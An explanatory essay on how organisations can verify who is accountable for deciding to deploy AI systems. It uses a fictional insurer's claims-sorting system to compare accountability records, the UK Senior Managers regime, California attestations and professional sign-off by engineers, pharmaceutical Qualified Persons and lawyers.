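# How organisations can verify human accountability for AI deployment decisions

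## What an organisation has to verify

Organisations now give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that people used to do, such as screening job applicants or choosing which insurance claim a person reads first. Laws, regulators and companies' own policies generally call for a person to answer for the decision to use these systems. Verifying human accountability means checking that this person exists, what they did before the system went live, and whether they will face consequences if the results are bad. Boards, auditors, regulators and courts all have reason to check, but they usually do so after the decision, with only records and recollections to work from.

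A deployment decision is the decision to put an AI system to a particular use, to extend that use or to keep the system running. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, as distinct from the company that built it. Keeping a system running counts as a decision because performance can decay after launch. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the NTIA, a US government agency, argued that whoever puts an AI system into the world should have to prove, throughout the system's life, that it performs as claimed.

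A fictional insurer sells home insurance in Europe. In January an analyst proposes using a vendor's AI system to read each new claim and sort it into a queue for immediate payment, a claims handler or the fraud team. In March a validator in the risk department, who neither built the system nor gains from its approval, tests it on 2,000 old claims. The head of claims approves it on 14 April, and it goes live a week later. In September a customer whose kitchen burned down complains of waiting eleven weeks in the fraud queue. When the regulator asks who was accountable, the insurer replies that a human was, but does not name the person.

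### Three claims inside one reply

In its reply, the insurer claims that one person identified the use, validated the outcomes and is responsible for the results. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false, and different records are relevant to each.

An organisation's claim about human accountability can be checked only if its terms are fixed in advance. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows from professional auditing a list of what a claim must specify before anyone examines the evidence. It must state the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The evidence then supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecidable. Zhao's example is a firm that states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. A single email contradicts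 the statement if it has an approval click in the agent's own chat window but no matching permission in the complete log of a separate authorisation server. If the server's log is missing, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable and name the missing record.

The first thing to verify is that the analyst identified the use. A proposal that describes the problem (simple claims take too long to pay) would support this if it was dated before the first meeting with the vendor and the analyst could not have altered the date. A vendor's sales presentation from the previous autumn that included the same three queues would refute it, as would a pilot already under way in another team. The organisation needs to know who identified the use because that person can explain what the system was for. Without that explanation, nobody can tell when staff have begun to use it for something else.

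The validator's supporting evidence is a test plan with pass marks set before the test, the data, all results including failures, and the exact version tested, in enough detail for a second tester to get the same numbers. The validator's claim fails if the second tester gets different numbers, if the live version is not the one tested, or if the figures came from the vendor's brochure. The test data can also weaken the claim, though this is less obvious. Old claims files record what the handlers decided, so a system that repeats the handlers' mistakes will score well on them. If the validator compared the system only with those decisions, the test measured agreement with the handlers, and the claim to have validated outcomes is too strong.

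The claim that the head of claims bears responsibility is the hardest to verify, because it concerns the future as well as the past. Good evidence would be a written delegation from the board giving her the power to approve and to halt, her acceptance of it before the launch, and terms that set a consequence for failure, such as a lost bonus or a duty to put things right. An earlier case in which the insurer applied those terms would be stronger evidence. Proof that she could not have refused, because the board had already announced the launch date, would refute the claim, as would proof that an assistant clicked "approve" from her account. A string of past failures with no consequence for anyone would seriously weaken it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of advanced AI, distinguishes answerability, which a record provides, from accountability,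 which also requires that the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction.

### Accountability, tasks, liability and daily review

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives the standard scholarly definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the insurer, the head of claims is the actor, and the forum may be the board, the regulator or a court.

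Doing a task is different from being accountable for it. Rudzicz (2025), in the university lecture *Responsible AI by Design*, gives a chart for each phase of a system's life that separates the two roles. At deployment, a platform engineer does the work and a product owner answers for it. By Rudzicz's quick test, an organisation that cannot put one name beside a consequential decision has a governance process but no accountability. One can object that a single name invites scapegoating, since the analyst, the validator and the vendor all shaped the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this concern but still want a single name, because they think it stops decisions from disappearing into committees. They add that the record should show who else was involved, so that one person is not blamed for a failure of the whole institution.

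Legal liability is a separate matter. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* treats accountability, responsibility and liability as related terms with different meanings. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the EU's insurance authority to national supervisors, makes the insurer ultimately responsible for the AI it uses, whether it built the system or bought it. The insurer may outsource some oversight functions but not the responsibility. So an insurer can owe a customer compensation even if nobody inside it is held accountable, and its head of claims can lose her job over a decision that broke no law. According to Zhao, an audit of records cannot settle legal responsibility.

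The most damaging confusion in practice is between approving a system and reviewing its outputs. The head of claims approved the system once, on 14 April, and the evidence is in one file. Every working day since, handlers have looked at claims that the system sent to the fraud team and either left them there or moved them. The evidence of that work is spread over months and includes how many claims the handlers moved, how long they spent on each, what their screens showed them, and what a second reader found in a sample. An article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq gives the example of a reviewer who may technically reject an output but has several hundred items to clear before the end of the day. An organisation has to verify both activities, because a sound approval in April does not show that anybody read the kitchen-fire claim in June, and careful reviews do not show that anyone weighed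 whether to use the system at all.

### The accountability record

An accountability record is the file showing who proposed an AI use, who checked it, who approved it and on what evidence. Its core is a set of attestations, each a signed statement by an identified person, the signatory, that specified facts are true. At the insurer, the analyst, the validator and the head of claims each sign only for their own part.

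Regulators have partly specified what belongs in the file. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) warns insurers that an examiner may ask for inventories of their models, evidence of validation and proof that they followed their own procedures. EIOPA annexes an illustrative list for higher-risk uses that includes the reasons for using AI, the staff who designed and implemented the model, why they chose one type of algorithm over others, and what level of performance is satisfactory. The list omits who approved the launch, on what date, and what would end the deployment. A regulator would look for those entries first in September. A minimal record for the insurer needs nine fields.

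| Field | The insurer's entry | What would expose a bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sort new home claims into three queues, so that simple ones get paid within five days | Staff also use the queues to set premiums |
| Alternatives considered | More handlers; fixed rules based on claim size; no change; the reason for rejecting each | The entry is newer than the vendor contract |
| Version | The vendor's model and the insurer's own instructions and settings, each with a fingerprint computed from the file | The live system has a different fingerprint |
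| Test results | Share of claims in the right queue, by type of claim, against pass marks from 1 March | A second tester cannot reproduce the figures |
| Limits of use | Home claims under €20,000; no refusal without a handler; the approval does not establish that a claim in the fraud queue is fraudulent | Logs contain larger claims, or refusals that no handler made |
| Names | Analyst, validator, head of claims, and anyone who objected, with the objection | A named person never saw the file |
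| Authority | The board's delegation to the head of claims to approve and to halt | The delegation had lapsed or covers less |
| Dates | Proposal, test, approval, launch, expiry | The approval is older than the test report |
| Conditions for stopping | Halt if more than 5% of sampled fraud-queue claims do not belong there, or if the vendor changes the model | The condition arose and the system kept running |

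The version field is probably the one most likely to fail. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software pipeline that authorised a release on fourteen evidence records, all with empty identity fields. The only identifier left was the same for two different releases. The paper also surveys the documentation of 47 software-delivery and AI platforms and finds none whose default record contains a fingerprint of the whole configuration (model version, instructions, tools, settings). Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and running agents do number their versions by default, but people can reassign those numbers. The survey covers only what vendors document, so it would have missed any undocumented feature. An insurer that wants this field filled will probably have to build the mechanism itself.

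Azarang also explains that names, authority and dates need separate fields because an approval counts only if it covers the exact version deployed, comes from someone entitled to give it, and is dated after the evidence it relies on. These checks are formal comparisons of records, so they do not show whether the head of claims thought about what she was approving.

The limits field draws mainly on *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which proposes ten questions that any decision record must answer, including what the decision does not establish and where someone can challenge it. Stating limits matters because people read status words too broadly and take "approved" to mean "safe for everything". To test how much a machine can check, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, with one defect in each variant. Software that checked only the format caught every variant with a required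 section missing and none of the others, and it accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. Further automatic checks can catch blanks and contradictory dates. Brandes designed the records, the defects and the checks, so the detection rates show how the tools work but predict little about real files. Whatever the test design, a false record with the right form passes every check that reads only the record.

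Checking whether the insurer's file is true therefore requires evidence from outside it, such as the vendor's delivery log or a record kept by someone the head of claims does not control. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of accountability records, or falsifying them. A true and complete record of a bad decision is still a good record, because it lets a reviewer find the mistake.

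### Stated controls, operating controls and evidence

The article on Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a control. The stated control describes what should happen. For example, an insurer's policy might say, "The head of claims approves every AI use before launch." The operating control makes it happen. At the insurer, that might be a purchasing form that catches AI inside a larger software package, a release system that blocks any version without an approval, and a rule that the validator's report reaches the head of claims a week before she decides. Evidence that the control operated includes approvals, refusals, exceptions and version histories. Extensive records don't prove that a control is useful. But if the head of claims keeps no records, an auditor can't verify that she read everything carefully.

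The article lists eight elements that an operating control needs: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger needs the closest scrutiny. If the vendor updates its model in July and nothing in the insurer's process treats the update as a new deployment decision, the approval of 14 April covers a version the insurer no longer uses, even though nobody has broken the policy as its writers understood it.

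Auditors drew this distinction long before AI. They say a control has operating effectiveness if it worked in practice over a period. An older standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, required them to determine whether a control operated as designed and whether the person performing it had the necessary authority and qualifications. Applying the second test to the insurer means asking whether the head of claims could understand the validator's report.

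### Four methods and a sceptical view

There are four main ways to test whether the names in the record can be relied on. A regulator can require a named senior manager to answer personally, so that the head of claims has her own money or career at stake. The insurer can require a qualified practitioner to sign off that the tests were adequate, which puts a professional reputation, and sometimes a licence, at risk. Auditors can check a sample of approvals to see whether the insurer's controls worked all year. Engineers can add digital signatures, codes made with a private key that show which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Sceptics argue against relying on human sign-off because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They say measured error rates and hard limits on the system would have protected the customer with the burned kitchen better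 than a name on a file.

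## The case for a named senior manager who answers personally

The insurer's staff may have thought they were being honest when they said "a human was accountable". In a large firm, a product meeting, a vendor review and a risk committee usually each approve part of an AI use. After the complaint about the kitchen fire, every member of those bodies can truthfully say that someone else approved the decisive part. People who favour personal accountability think that responsibility normally disappears this way, without anyone lying. They want the firm to name in advance one person who must explain the result, and they want an outside body to be able to fine that person or bar them from the industry.

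The UK built a system on this idea after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound.

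Supporters value the regime partly because an outsider can check whether a given head of claims is on the FCA's public register of approved managers. No register can confirm that an "AI governance committee" was responsible for anything. Supporters also argue that a firm that expects AI to earn more than any likely fine can treat the fine as a running cost. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA commissioned from Sheldon Mills, argues that personal accountability could discourage this in a technological arms race, because the individual stays at risk whatever the firm can afford. The FCA's rules also forbid a firm to pay a fine that the FCA has imposed on one of its staff. Mills offers this as a reasoned expectation, and psychologists have tested in experiments whether personal stakes make people more careful.

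### How the regime works

If the insurer's claims business is in Britain, someone checking its reply would begin with the firm's Statements of Responsibilities, which set out what each senior manager answers for, and find whose statement covered claims handling on 14 April. Whether the head of claims is a senior manager depends on the functions the regulators define, not on her job title. These include a chief operations function, a chief risk function and one for anybody else who has overall responsibility for a business area. If she runs claims and reports directly to the board, the firm probably needs approval for her under the last of these. If she reports to the chief operating officer, his statement should cover claims and the insurer should name him in its answer to the regulator.

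The firm then applies to the regulator, which approves the candidate only if she is fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. Once she is approved, the public register shows her name, her function and the dates she held it. The register also shows people whom the FCA has banned. It omits her Statement of Responsibilities, so a journalist can confirm that she was a senior manager, but only the regulator, or an auditor with access to the firm's files, can confirm that she was responsible for claims.

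At least once a year, the firm must consider whether there are grounds for withdrawing her approval and tell the regulator if it finds any. Every year, the firm also issues its own certificates of fitness to less senior staff whose jobs could do significant harm. These checks assess the person, so a clean result would be little evidence about the claims system unless whoever ran the check also looked at how the manager had handled it.

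The regime centres on the reasonable steps test. To penalise the head of claims for a breach by the firm, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was a senior manager at the time, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing. Under Parliament's original legislation, managers would have had to prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament changed this in 2016. Managers also have to follow conduct rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these require them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation.

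The regulator would examine the head of claims' conduct only if the customer's eleven weeks in the fraud queue amounted to a breach by the insurer, most obviously of the FCA's rule that insurers handle claims promptly and fairly. It would then ask what she read before approving the system, what reports she asked for afterwards, and how quickly she acted when those reports showed the delays.

If she fails the test, the regulator can fine her, censure her publicly, restrict her approval or ban her from the industry. The closest precedent for an AI deployment is a bank's change of computer system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers lost access. The two regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps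 to ensure that the bank got enough assurance of the supplier's readiness to run the platform. A head of claims who approved an AI system based on the vendor's own figures would have a similar problem.

The Abarca case supports the claim that a regulator can trace a technology failure to one person's omissions. It also shows how slow the process is, because the fine came five years after the failure. Addleshaw Goddard think managers can already learn a good deal about AI from past cases. They read the regime as requiring managers to consider the use carefully, understand what the tool depends on, examine how the firm tested it, take care over approval and monitor its performance. They add that regulators decided most of these cases before firms used AI as they do now.

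### The Treasury Committee, the Mills Review and the FCA's examples

Members of Parliament were less confident that the old cases were enough. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, called for the FCA to issue practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the guidance to cover how much senior managers need to understand about the systems they oversee. Addleshaw Goddard report that witnesses described managers struggling to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that the committee also seems to have heard that fear of personal liability was holding back adoption. Managers may therefore be approving tools they don't understand and refusing others they might safely approve, and a clearer standard would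 help with both problems.

In July, Mills described where the regime is likely to come under strain, using a scale of five roles a person can have in relation to an AI system. The last column of the table applies the scale to the insurer.

| Level | Person's role | Mills's finding on the Senior Managers Regime | Possible use at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses AI as a tool | Works effectively | A handler asks AI to summarise a claim |
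| 2 | Collaborator: works alongside AI | Works effectively | A handler and the system draft a letter together |
| 3 | Consultant: AI recommends, the person decides | Works effectively, but may need real challenge of AI output | The system suggests refusing a claim and a handler decides |
| 4 | Approver: AI prepares, the person authorises | Accountability stays clear, oversight gets harder | The system prepares payments and a handler releases them |
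| 5 | Observer: AI acts within limits, the person monitors | Pressure point: meaningful human control is hard to show | The system moves claims between queues by itself |

The insurer's system belongs in two rows of this table. No claim can be refused without a handler, which looks like level 3. But the system chooses which queue each claim joins without anyone authorising it, which is level 5. That step caused the wait that harmed the customer with the burned kitchen, whose claim was never refused. A firm that classified the whole deployment by its most visible human decision would have placed it in the range where Mills thinks the regime works well.

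Mills reports that no firm argued for changing the accountability model. Respondents wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, which Mills thinks would give them confidence to adopt more autonomous systems. This agreement is some evidence that the regime is workable, but weaker evidence that it protects customers, since the firms have worked under it for years and a familiar rule is cheaper for them than a new one.

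It is uncertain how much of the industry has reached levels 4 and 5. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. On those figures, the regime's hardest cases are still a minority among the firms that took part, but most of them have already installed the technology that would produce more such cases.

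The FCA answered the committee on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. It contains 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Several of the failings that the FCA found concern the accountability record. According to the National Law Review's summary, some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance arrangements. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions, and arrangements added later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve AI uses, or relied on vendors' assurances without testing them.

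These findings count against the strongest version of the case for named managers. All of these firms were already subject to the regime's standards for senior staff, yet some could not show who had approved an AI use or on what evidence. A name on the register gives the regulator somebody to question, but it doesn't make the firm record decisions when it makes them. Supporters can fairly reply that the regulator can use the regime to correct this. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported lawyers' warnings that failings at more than 200 companies would lead to supervision and enforcement.

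According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also considers it good practice for a senior manager to own the risks of an AI use from the design stage onwards, and expects a firm to be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. The insurer's reply in September would fail on both counts. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) highlights an FCA example in which a firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment. Such a panel is a useful check on the accountable manager, but it would recreate the committee problem if it approved uses in her place.

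Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes the FCA's warning that manual review can create false comfort and turn into box-ticking. So for the head of claims, having a handler look at every refusal would not by itself count as a reasonable step. She would also need some idea of how often handlers disagree with the system and what happens when they do.

### California's narrower signature

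California asks executives to swear to much less. Its privacy regulations, in force since 1 January 2026, require a business to carry out a risk assessment before it uses personal information in certain ways, including using automated technology to make a significant decision about someone. The regulations' list of significant decisions includes hiring but not home insurance claims, so an employer that screens job applicants with AI is a better example here than the insurer.

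Section 7157 of the regulations requires the signatory to belong to the business's executive management team, be directly responsible for its compliance with the risk-assessment rules, know enough about the assessments to give accurate information, and have authority to submit it. The filing goes to the California Privacy Protection Agency and gives the period covered, the number of assessments the business conducted or updated for each type of activity, and the categories of personal information involved. The executive attests that the business conducted the assessments and declares, under penalty of perjury, that the information in the filing is true and correct.

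The first filings cover assessments from 2026 and 2027 and are due on 1 April 2028. After that, filings are due on 1 April of the year following any year in which the business carried out an assessment. The business must keep each assessment, including earlier versions, until the activity ends or until five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later.

An employer could buy a screening tool that rejects good applicants, write a superficial assessment of it and count that assessment in its filing, and its executive could still sign without committing perjury. The executive attests only that an assessment exists and that a few facts about it are accurate, not that the tool works or that the employer was right to use it. Nor does the executive agree to answer for the applicants the tool wrongly turned away.

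Perjury also requires a person to state something they know or believe to be false. Under the British test, an honest manager can fail through carelessness, without having signed anything untrue. California's penalty is heavier because it is criminal, but it applies to a narrower kind of fault.

The assessment behind the filing is better evidence of who was involved in a deployment decision. The regulations require each assessment to name the people who reviewed or approved it, and one of them must have authority to take part in deciding whether the activity goes ahead. The agency doesn't receive assessments automatically, but it can demand them, and the business then has 30 days to hand them over. An investigator would do best to start with the sworn filing, then ask for the approvals counted in it.

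### Government officials and AI developers

Governments have had to decide whether a named official answers for an AI policy or for each use of AI. From September 2024, Australia's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government required agencies to designate accountable officials. Under the accompanying standard, these officials were responsible for implementing the policy, but not for individual AI uses unless the agency chose otherwise. A member of the public harmed by a particular system could have found that the named official had no say over it. The second version of the policy, which took effect in December 2025, closed much of this gap by requiring an accountable owner for each use within its scope.

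In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) required federal agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. The Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system, but only through a written determination, and the agency must track and report its waivers. A waiver is unusually good evidence of a personal decision because it records that a specific official knew of a requirement, chose to set it aside and gave a reason. An ordinary approval seldom shows as much, because the official was expected to sign it.

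The companies that build the most capable models also have named approvers, under safety policies they wrote themselves. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. They had to share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

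Both documents identify who is responsible, but they are weak on the other half of the British model, because no outside body approves that person, no public register lists their responsibilities, and neither policy sets a personal penalty for getting a release wrong. The company can also rewrite the policy. If the company publishes enough, an outsider can therefore check whether it followed its own procedure, but has no independent standard to hold the chief executive to. The policies cover decisions to release a model, so an insurer that uses the model must still answer for its own decision to deploy it.

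### What counts as reasonable when the model keeps changing

The main objection to the British approach is that nobody has said what its central test, reasonable steps, means for AI. Mills himself raised a version of this objection. According to the blog Burning Cost (2026), he asked what reasonable steps could mean when a pricing model contains components the firm did not build and "updates on a schedule you did not approve". If the insurer's vendor changes its model every week, the system that held up the kitchen-fire claim in June may be eight versions later than the one the head of claims approved. Nobody could expect her to examine all eight, and a test that is impossible to meet gives her no guidance and gives an enforcer too much discretion.

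Addleshaw Goddard shows that the difficulty remains even when a manager has been careful. The firm imagines a manager who adopts a tool that did well in a pilot, after being advised that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases, and puts imperfect safeguards in place. Average processing time falls from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases customers get the same result as before. In the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the present rules. A manager deciding in advance has good reason to be nervous if experienced regulatory lawyers cannot settle an invented case with all the facts supplied.

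The regulators have replied that the test is open by design and already applies. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England said in the spring that existing frameworks cover AI and that they will intervene in proportion to risk. David Geale, an FCA executive director, had told the Treasury Committee that managers should demonstrate that they understood and controlled the risks in their own areas. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, he saw no need for a new senior manager role for AI. The October examples add some detail to the test. Mondaq reports that the FCA suggests negotiating contracts that give firms notice of model updates, and The Paypers reports that the FCA's examples of poor practice include failing to adapt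 monitoring as systems change. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA has promised to update the examples as the technology develops.

The Mills review supports this reply. It finds that checking a model once, at launch, does not always deal well with models that drift. It calls for testing to continue in operation, with controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds. On this view, the head of claims has to approve the arrangement for handling new versions, not every version. That arrangement stays the same long enough for a person to examine it.

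At the insurer, that arrangement might require the vendor to give two days' notice of each update. The insurer would run every new version on the same 500 old claims before it went live, and block it if the share of claims sent to the fraud queue changed by more than an agreed amount. The head of claims would see the results monthly and have the authority to halt the system. An investigator could then check her conduct by comparing the vendor's delivery log with the test runs, and her actions with any failed tests. If the vendor refused to give notice, she would have to decide whether to accept that, narrow the system's use or find another supplier. The Abarca case suggests that she would be unwise to rely on the supplier's word.

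This answers the part of the objection about constant change, but not the question of how much is enough. The insurer's own record sets the stopping point at 5% of sampled claims wrongly placed in the fraud queue, and no regulator has said whether 5%, 2% or 10% is reasonable. The FCA's case studies create no new requirements, and David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks they reveal little about what the regulator expects (Rundle 2026, as summarised in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). For now, the clearest standard an enforcer has is often the one the firm wrote for itself. That makes a written threshold valuable as evidence, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the threshold vague.

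Mondaq also reports that the FCA does not expect senior managers to know every technical detail of a model, only enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area. This is sensible, since few heads of claims could judge whether 500 old claims are a fair sample or whether the pass marks were too lenient. The reasonable steps for a head of claims therefore include relying on someone who can judge those things, and having good grounds to believe that person is competent.

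## The case for sign-off by a qualified professional

The head of claims can be senior without being able to spot a biased sample of old claims, or to tell whether the person she relies on can. People who favour professional sign-off want deployment decisions to be signed by a qualified practitioner who has proven competence to judge the matter and has examined the work. They also want an outside body to be able to stop that person practising if they sign carelessly.

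An outside licensing body also makes a practitioner's refusal harder for an employer to get around. If an analyst will not approve a launch that the board has already announced, the employer can find another analyst. A licensed engineer can say that signing would put their licence at risk, and anyone hired instead would face the same risk. Engineering, medicine manufacture and litigation have worked this way for decades, though they differ in how closely the signatory must examine the work.

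### The engineer's seal

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers. An applicant normally needs an approved degree, several years of supervised experience and references, and must pass two exams, one on fundamentals and one on practice in a chosen field. The boards draft common rules through the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), and each state adopts its own version.

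The seal is a stamp with the engineer's name, state and licence number. Under NCEES's *Model Rules*, engineers put it on final drawings, reports and calculations, with a signature and date, to certify that they did the work or had "responsible charge" of it. An engineer had responsible charge only if four conditions were met and documented:

- The client brought the job to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
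- The engineer supervised the preparation and contributed to it before it was finished.
- The engineer reviewed the final documents.
- The engineer had authority to change those documents, and made any changes they needed.

Under the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) position statement *Responsible Charge*, engineers who review drawings after someone else has prepared them, without having taken part in the design, do not meet the definition of responsible charge. The Model Rules are nearly as strict about an engineer who takes over another's design. The successor must assemble a complete file, including calculations and building code research, and may keep only work such as the drafting.

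Checking usually starts with a complaint, which anybody may file with the state board. If investigators find probable cause, the engineer gets at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. Under California Code of Regulations, title 16, section 404.1, engineers must show that they made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough about the project to do so, but they do not have to win an argument about those decisions. Questions may cover the design criteria, the methods of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of alternatives. North Carolina's transport department reminds engineers in its ethics training that they carry the burden of proving responsible charge (NCDOT, 2026).

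An auditor could use this test for AI with very little effort. They could ask the head of claims why the pass marks are where they are and what she would have done if the system had failed. These questions would expose most people who approved a system without reading the file. Someone who studied the file the night before the interview could still answer them, so the auditor should also ask about matters the file leaves out.

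A board can suspend or revoke a licence, but the penalties are often smaller. *What are the Most Common Ethics Violations for Professional Engineers*, a page by PDH-Pro, which sells courses to engineers, lists a case in which an engineer received a reprimand and a $1,000 penalty for sealing work they had neither done nor directly supervised. One case is weak evidence about boards in general, but this penalty is much milder than the loss of livelihood that supporters of sign-off tend to have in mind.

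The Model Rules also require engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers the public. An unlicensed validator at an insurer has no comparable duty to cite when a manager pressures them.

### The Qualified Person

EU law requires every company that makes medicines to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal. Under the 2001 medicines directive, this person normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject, and two years' practical experience of testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer.

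The Qualified Person must certify each batch in a register before the company can sell it. The certificate means that the company made and checked the batch according to the law and the marketing authorisation. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's approval of that medicine, and it sets out how to make the medicine and which tests it must pass. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Member states enforce the Qualified Person's duty through administrative measures or a professional code, and may suspend that person as soon as proceedings begin.

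Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets Qualified Persons certify medicines without watching them being made. They can rely on other people's checks and on the factory's quality system, as long as they have detailed knowledge of the steps they are responsible for. Where several factories contribute to a batch, a Qualified Person at each can sign a "confirmation" covering the steps carried out there. The Qualified Person who certifies the finished batch may then share responsibility with those who signed confirmations.

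The Qualified Person is a closer precedent than the engineer for approving a bought-in AI system. An insurer that buys a model from a vendor took no part in designing it and cannot redo its calculations, so nobody at the insurer could claim responsible charge of it. A Qualified Person certifies each batch of a product that other people made, against a standard set beforehand, and each new version of a vendor's model is a kind of batch. But no regulator has approved a specification for sorting home insurance claims, so a practitioner at the insurer would be certifying against pass marks that the insurer chose.

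### The lawyer's signature

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every pleading and motion filed in a US federal civil case, unless the party has no lawyer and signs personally. The lawyer must be licensed to practise and permitted to appear in that court.

A lawyer who files a court paper, or later argues from it, certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Courts judge the inquiry by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so an honest lawyer who checked nothing can still break the rule.

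The opposing side does most of the checking. An opponent who wants a penalty under Rule 11 must first serve the motion on the lawyer and allow 21 days for the lawyer to withdraw the paper. A judge can also order a lawyer to explain a paper without waiting for the opponent. The penalty can be no greater than is needed to deter a repeat. It can be an instruction, a fine paid to the court or, in some cases, payment of the opponent's legal costs. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. A judge cannot take away a lawyer's licence under Rule 11, but can refer the lawyer to the body that has that power.

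In February 2025, a federal court in Wyoming applied the rule to a motion drafted with the help of AI, in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, one of many such cases. A lawyer had used his firm's AI tool, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion had not read it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each. The rule let the court hold all three lawyers responsible without deciding how the AI tool had gone wrong.

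The opposing side exposed the false citations because it had a reason to look up every case and could do so in minutes. Nobody with a similar reason and ability to check reads an insurer's deployment file. The customer with the burned kitchen never sees it, and the regulator sees it only on request. An organisation that requires a sign-off like a lawyer's, but has no opponent checking the work, therefore gets much less protection than a court does.

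### What the professions say about AI-assisted work

NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to its licensees in January 2026 as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, with a letter explaining that it was not law or rule in Idaho. The statement leaves ultimate responsibility with the licensed professional. Under it, engineers must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and they must check its outputs independently before using them. NCEES also asks state boards to write specific rules.

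Engineers have not settled whether they can properly check AI output before signing it off. Raybon, who runs Florida's licensing board and has to enforce the answer, asked in *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025) whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board writing in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), would have investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett also suggests that firms start by using AI for scheduling and summaries, well before using it on sealed documents. NSPE's announcement of a web event, *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), reports that a working group of the society is examining how AI affects engineers' obligations.

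NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a smaller proposal that may prove useful outside engineering. It would separate the signature from the seal, which people often merge. A signature would authenticate a document, while a seal would represent that the professional is "in responsible control" of it. An approval button in an insurer's software usually serves only as a signature, but people read it as both.

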